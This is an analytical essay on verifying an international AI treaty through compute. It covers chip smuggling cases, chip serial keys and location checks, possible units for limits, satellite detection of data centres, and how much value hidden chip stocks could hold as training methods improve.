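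The best-documented attempt to count chips in the field is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) draws together the press reports. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

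Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The missing chips may therefore have been in storage. Even so, the audit is a discouraging sign for counting chips under a treaty. The first count missed more than a third of the chips, even though Nvidia knew what it had made and Megaspeed had good reason to stay on friendly terms with its supplier.

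Larger figures rest on weaker evidence. Grunewald cites a press report, based on two people's accounts, that intermediaries moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Some of these chips may also be counted in the Megaspeed case or the Malaysian trade data, so the figures can't simply be added together.

Smuggling makes the initial chip count in any agreement less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If China declared only the chips it had bought openly, its declaration would match the sellers' records, because the smuggled chips would be recorded under the name of a company in another country.

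### Serial numbers, keys and location checks

A registry could link each chip's serial number to its owner and its declared location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. With one, a company could not get the same chips counted in two warehouses, as long as the inspectors wrote down the serial numbers.

A number printed on a chip is as easy to copy as one painted on a missile canister, but a chip, unlike a missile, can also prove its identity electronically. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip and records a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Without the secret key, no one can forge a new signature, even after seeing many earlier ones. Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100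 and its successors, mainly so that cloud customers can check that the chip they are using is genuine.

To copy this identifier, a cheater would have to extract the key from the silicon or get it from the manufacturer. Getting it from the manufacturer is a bigger concern in a treaty than in ordinary business, because the government that wants to cheat may control the manufacturer.

The same exchange can also show how far away a chip could be. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a number and receives the signed reply four milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The chip cannot be in China, whose nearest territory is well over 1,000 kilometres from Singapore. A cheater can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer, because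 the signal cannot travel any faster.

On real networks, signals take indirect routes and wait in queues, so an honest owner's chip may reply too late to prove where it is. Inspectors would need servers near the main data centres, and both sides would have to trust those servers. As with missile tags, frequent false alarms would make it easy for a cheater to pass off a real violation as another false alarm.

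In written testimony for the same hearing, Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed a tracking technology called "Fleet Intelligence" to help detect and prevent smuggling (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not say how many chips it covered or how often it had caught anyone, and he added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

The main difficulty is a chip that never responds. An owner can disconnect it from outside networks and still use it to train a model. The registry would then show that the chip was missing, but not where it was. The United States never had even that much information about a hidden SS-20. The owner could claim that the chip had burned out and been scrapped, so a treaty would need inspectors to examine dead chips, much as arms inspectors watched workers destroy missiles.

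Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless their owners regularly renew a licence. A smuggled chip would then work only until its licence ran out. This is much stronger than a serial number, but manufacturers would have to build it in or owners would have to install it, so it would do little about chips already hidden. Governments would also worry that a foreign rival could switch off chips that their hospitals or armed forces relied on.

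A location check can be accurate without showing who is using the chips. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. A location check would have correctly placed those chips in Malaysia while Chinese engineers used them from thousands of kilometres away. According to McGuire, the United States restricted the renting of large numbers of such chips on 16 November 2026. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably provide almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

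### What a limit should count

The simplest limit would be on the number of chips, but chips differ in computing power. In 2026, Nvidia's chips average nearly four times the computing power of an H100, and Huawei's about 0.6 times. A limit of one million chips would therefore allow a country using Nvidia's chips about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, and a country using Huawei's about 600,000. It would also encourage everyone to buy the most powerful chips available, just as a limit on missiles but not warheads would have favoured the ten-warhead SS-24 over the single-warhead SS-25.

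A limit on computing power would avoid this. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications, and chips often perform differently in use.

Memory and the connections between chips also matter, especially for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. So each H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A country that replaced old chips with new ones could have increased its capacity to run agents by almost that factor without exceeding a limit on H100-equivalents.

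A third option is to limit the operations used to train a model. This comes closer to what most proposals are meant to prevent, but nobody can see operations from outside a data centre. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set such a limit, and these range from MIRI's 10^24 operations to 10^27, a thousand times higher. MIRI's draft also has a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Without it, a developer could take a model just within the main limit and keep improving it.

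AI companies have discussed limiting results instead. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. And although a company can report the loss of a model it admits to having, a foreign government cannot measure the loss of a secret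 one.

| Unit | What inspectors could check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial numbers and keys | Treats weak and powerful chips alike |
| Computing power | Chip models and their specifications | Ignores memory and connections between chips |
| Training operations | Records and equipment inside a data centre | The same number produces better models as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | Tests on a declared model | Leaves out what a model learns later |

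The first two units are the most useful for finding hidden stocks because they describe physical objects. An agreement could combine them with a limit on training, as START combined limits on launchers with limits on warheads.

### What a data centre shows from outside

START's displays worked because satellites could recognise a launcher once it was out of its garage. Nobody can move 100,000 working chips into the open, so analysts look for their power and cooling equipment instead.

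Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how visible this equipment would be at data centres of different sizes. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts (MW) and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. It would probably have cooling towers, which are found at only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could use the same type of cooling equipment as a hotel or a hospital.

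| H100s at one site | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A large industrial site, unless the owner disguises it |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure for the smallest detectable site, 10,000 H100s, rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, while an owner who tried to hide a site might conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

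Sites below the power threshold will also be able to hold more computing power over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, reports that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site just small enough to escape notice could hold about four times as much computing power after three years.

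Electricity records can help find data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate. But so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137. An owner could also generate power on site, which grid records would not show. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might secretly power even a very large data centre.

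Some reported chip destinations have already looked implausible because of the power the chips would need. According to Grunewald, one company in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed more than 100 MW, when all of Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred MW. Anyone who had compared the order with the available power would have had reason to ask where the servers were going.

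Analysts are getting much better at measuring large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites by September 2026, up from 15 percent in the earlier figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own, and that images provide an independent check. However, Epoch AI finds most of its sites through announcements, news reports and similar leads, so its coverage does not show that it could find a site whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

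Satellite images also reveal more about a site's power supply than about its computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW for AI. They estimated that it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so analysts who assumed that the campus used Nvidia chips would have greatly overestimated its computing power.

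Inspectors inside a declared data centre could settle this. Suppose the owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 200 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They could also have each chip sign a number with its key, in case the owner has replaced the missing chips with fakes.

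*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests cameras to detect anyone moving chips between inspections, and checks of the building's design for hidden rooms. Many data centres already have cameras, so this might be easier to accept than inspectors inside a missile plant would have been. But the owner may have secrets on the chips, such as a valuable AI model or military data.

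Short-notice inspections should work better against data centres than they did against SS-25 launchers, which could drive into the forest. A cheater could load chips onto lorries, but the cooling towers and power lines would stay behind. The cheater would also lose computing time while moving and reinstalling the chips. In 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed between a few weeks and about three months to get new hardware running after delivery.

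None of this helps inspectors who do not know where to go. Baker and colleagues think data centres that were underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with their methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether anyone could build underwater sites on the scale that leading AI models require and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

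### How much a hidden stock could do

Nitze argued in 1987 that hidden missiles would lose their military value without tests, trained troops and bases. Hidden chips need something like a base, because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat whenever they run. But their owner can test them indoors, without anything as visible as a flight test, and its engineers can gain all the experience they need on legal chips.

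Hidden chips can also serve their purpose while still hidden, unlike a hidden missile, which affects a war only when someone fires it or a crisis only when someone reveals it. The chips could spend a year training a model, and the model would still exist after inspectors found the chips and switched them off. Its owner could copy it onto a few disks. Detection "in time to respond" would therefore have to mean detection before training finished.

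If monitors track every new chip, searchers only have to find those hidden before tracking began, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Those chips would gradually fail, and the owner could not replace them. But better methods could raise the remaining chips' total capability faster than failures reduced it, whereas an SS-20 hidden in 1988 would still have carried three warheads in 1991.

It is uncertain how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that amounts to a threefold improvement each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested publicly known methods from 2019 to 2025 by training small models. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times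 each year. Their largest models were trained with only 10^19 operations, so the rate for leading models may be different. Because much of the progress came from data, restricting research into algorithms would leave much of it unrestricted.

Progress appears to have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for the research organisation METR. The figures cover 13 models tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

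This does not mean that methods improved seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more chips. A forum user objected in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research using computing power it already had. This explanation is plausible, and a few months of data are not enough to establish a lasting trend. But it would still concern treaty monitors, because if two years of research can take effect within months, a hidden stock of chips could also become much more useful in a short time.

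The following example, whose starting numbers are all illustrative, shows how much the rate matters. In it, a country hides 100,000 H100s when an agreement begins, and a tenth of the working chips fail each year. The table gives the number of H100s that would be needed to do the same work with the methods available at the start.

| Years after the agreement | Chips still working | Value if methods improve 1.9-fold a year | Value if methods improve 3-fold a year |
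|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 171,000 | 270,000 |
| 2 | 81,000 | 292,000 | 729,000 |
| 3 | 72,900 | 500,000 | 1,970,000 |

At the faster rate, the hidden stock would be equivalent to nearly 2 million H100s after three years. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. The example assumes that the secret project keeps up with the best methods, which would be difficult if it could not hire openly or if the agreement had slowed research everywhere. If methods stopped improving, the stock would shrink to 72,900.

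Whether 100,000 hidden chips would matter also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. If other countries could keep using more than 50 million H100-equivalents and improving their own methods, the hidden chips would be about 0.2 percent of the total and would hardly affect who was ahead. If the agreement had stopped everyone else from training advanced models, the same chips could put their owner in the lead. Lowenthal had warned of the same effect with deep missile reductions.

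Under MIRI's much stricter limit, the country in the example would need only about 400 H100s to complete a banned training run within a month, and it would have 250 times that many. No known method could reliably find 400 chips in an ordinary building.

The country would also have to decide whether to keep its 100,000 chips together or spread them out. At a single site they would need about 130 MW, and a satellite would have a good chance of finding them. Spread over 100 sites, they would need little more than 1 MW at each. If each small site had a 2 percent chance of being found in a year, independently of the others, searchers would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If each site had only a 0.1 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10 percent. Splitting the chips up helps a cheater only if each site is very well hidden. Running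 100 sites also takes more staff, any of whom might talk.

### The Oxford report

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) is the most optimistic detailed study of these problems. It concludes that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

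Harack and colleagues deliberately made the task hard. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover.

Their answers vary with the type of agreement. Countries could already verify a project in which they pooled their AI resources. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, such as a limit on training, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification of AI-enabled weapons would remain limited even then, because they move around and armed forces would not want foreigners to examine them.

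One scheme would place simple devices, built only for verification, in each data centre. The two sides would also set up a separate data centre that both had checked, where they could run computations on sensitive information without revealing it to each other. The partial X-ray at Votkinsk had a similar purpose.

This plan is reasonable for declared data centres, but devices installed there cannot detect chips in hidden ones. The Oxford report also includes satellites, power monitoring and whistleblowers, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the proposals they compared, including this one, focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. This gap is more serious under the assumption that small data centres can train large models together, because small ones are the hardest to find. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think research should concentrate on finding unknown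 chips, since progress there may be harder.

The five-year forecast also depends on governments starting soon and trusting the equipment. CargoScan was one machine at one gate, and inspectors had been at Votkinsk for about 20 months before they could use it regularly. Devices in thousands of data centres would give each side many more opportunities to object. Meanwhile, better methods would keep reducing the number of chips a developer needed.

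An agreement that came sooner could require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not check, as MIRI's draft does. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that the chips were off, because a data centre without power does no computing. The cost would be high and fall on many companies not involved in the most advanced AI. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers with the most computing power were probably using less than half of the world's total.
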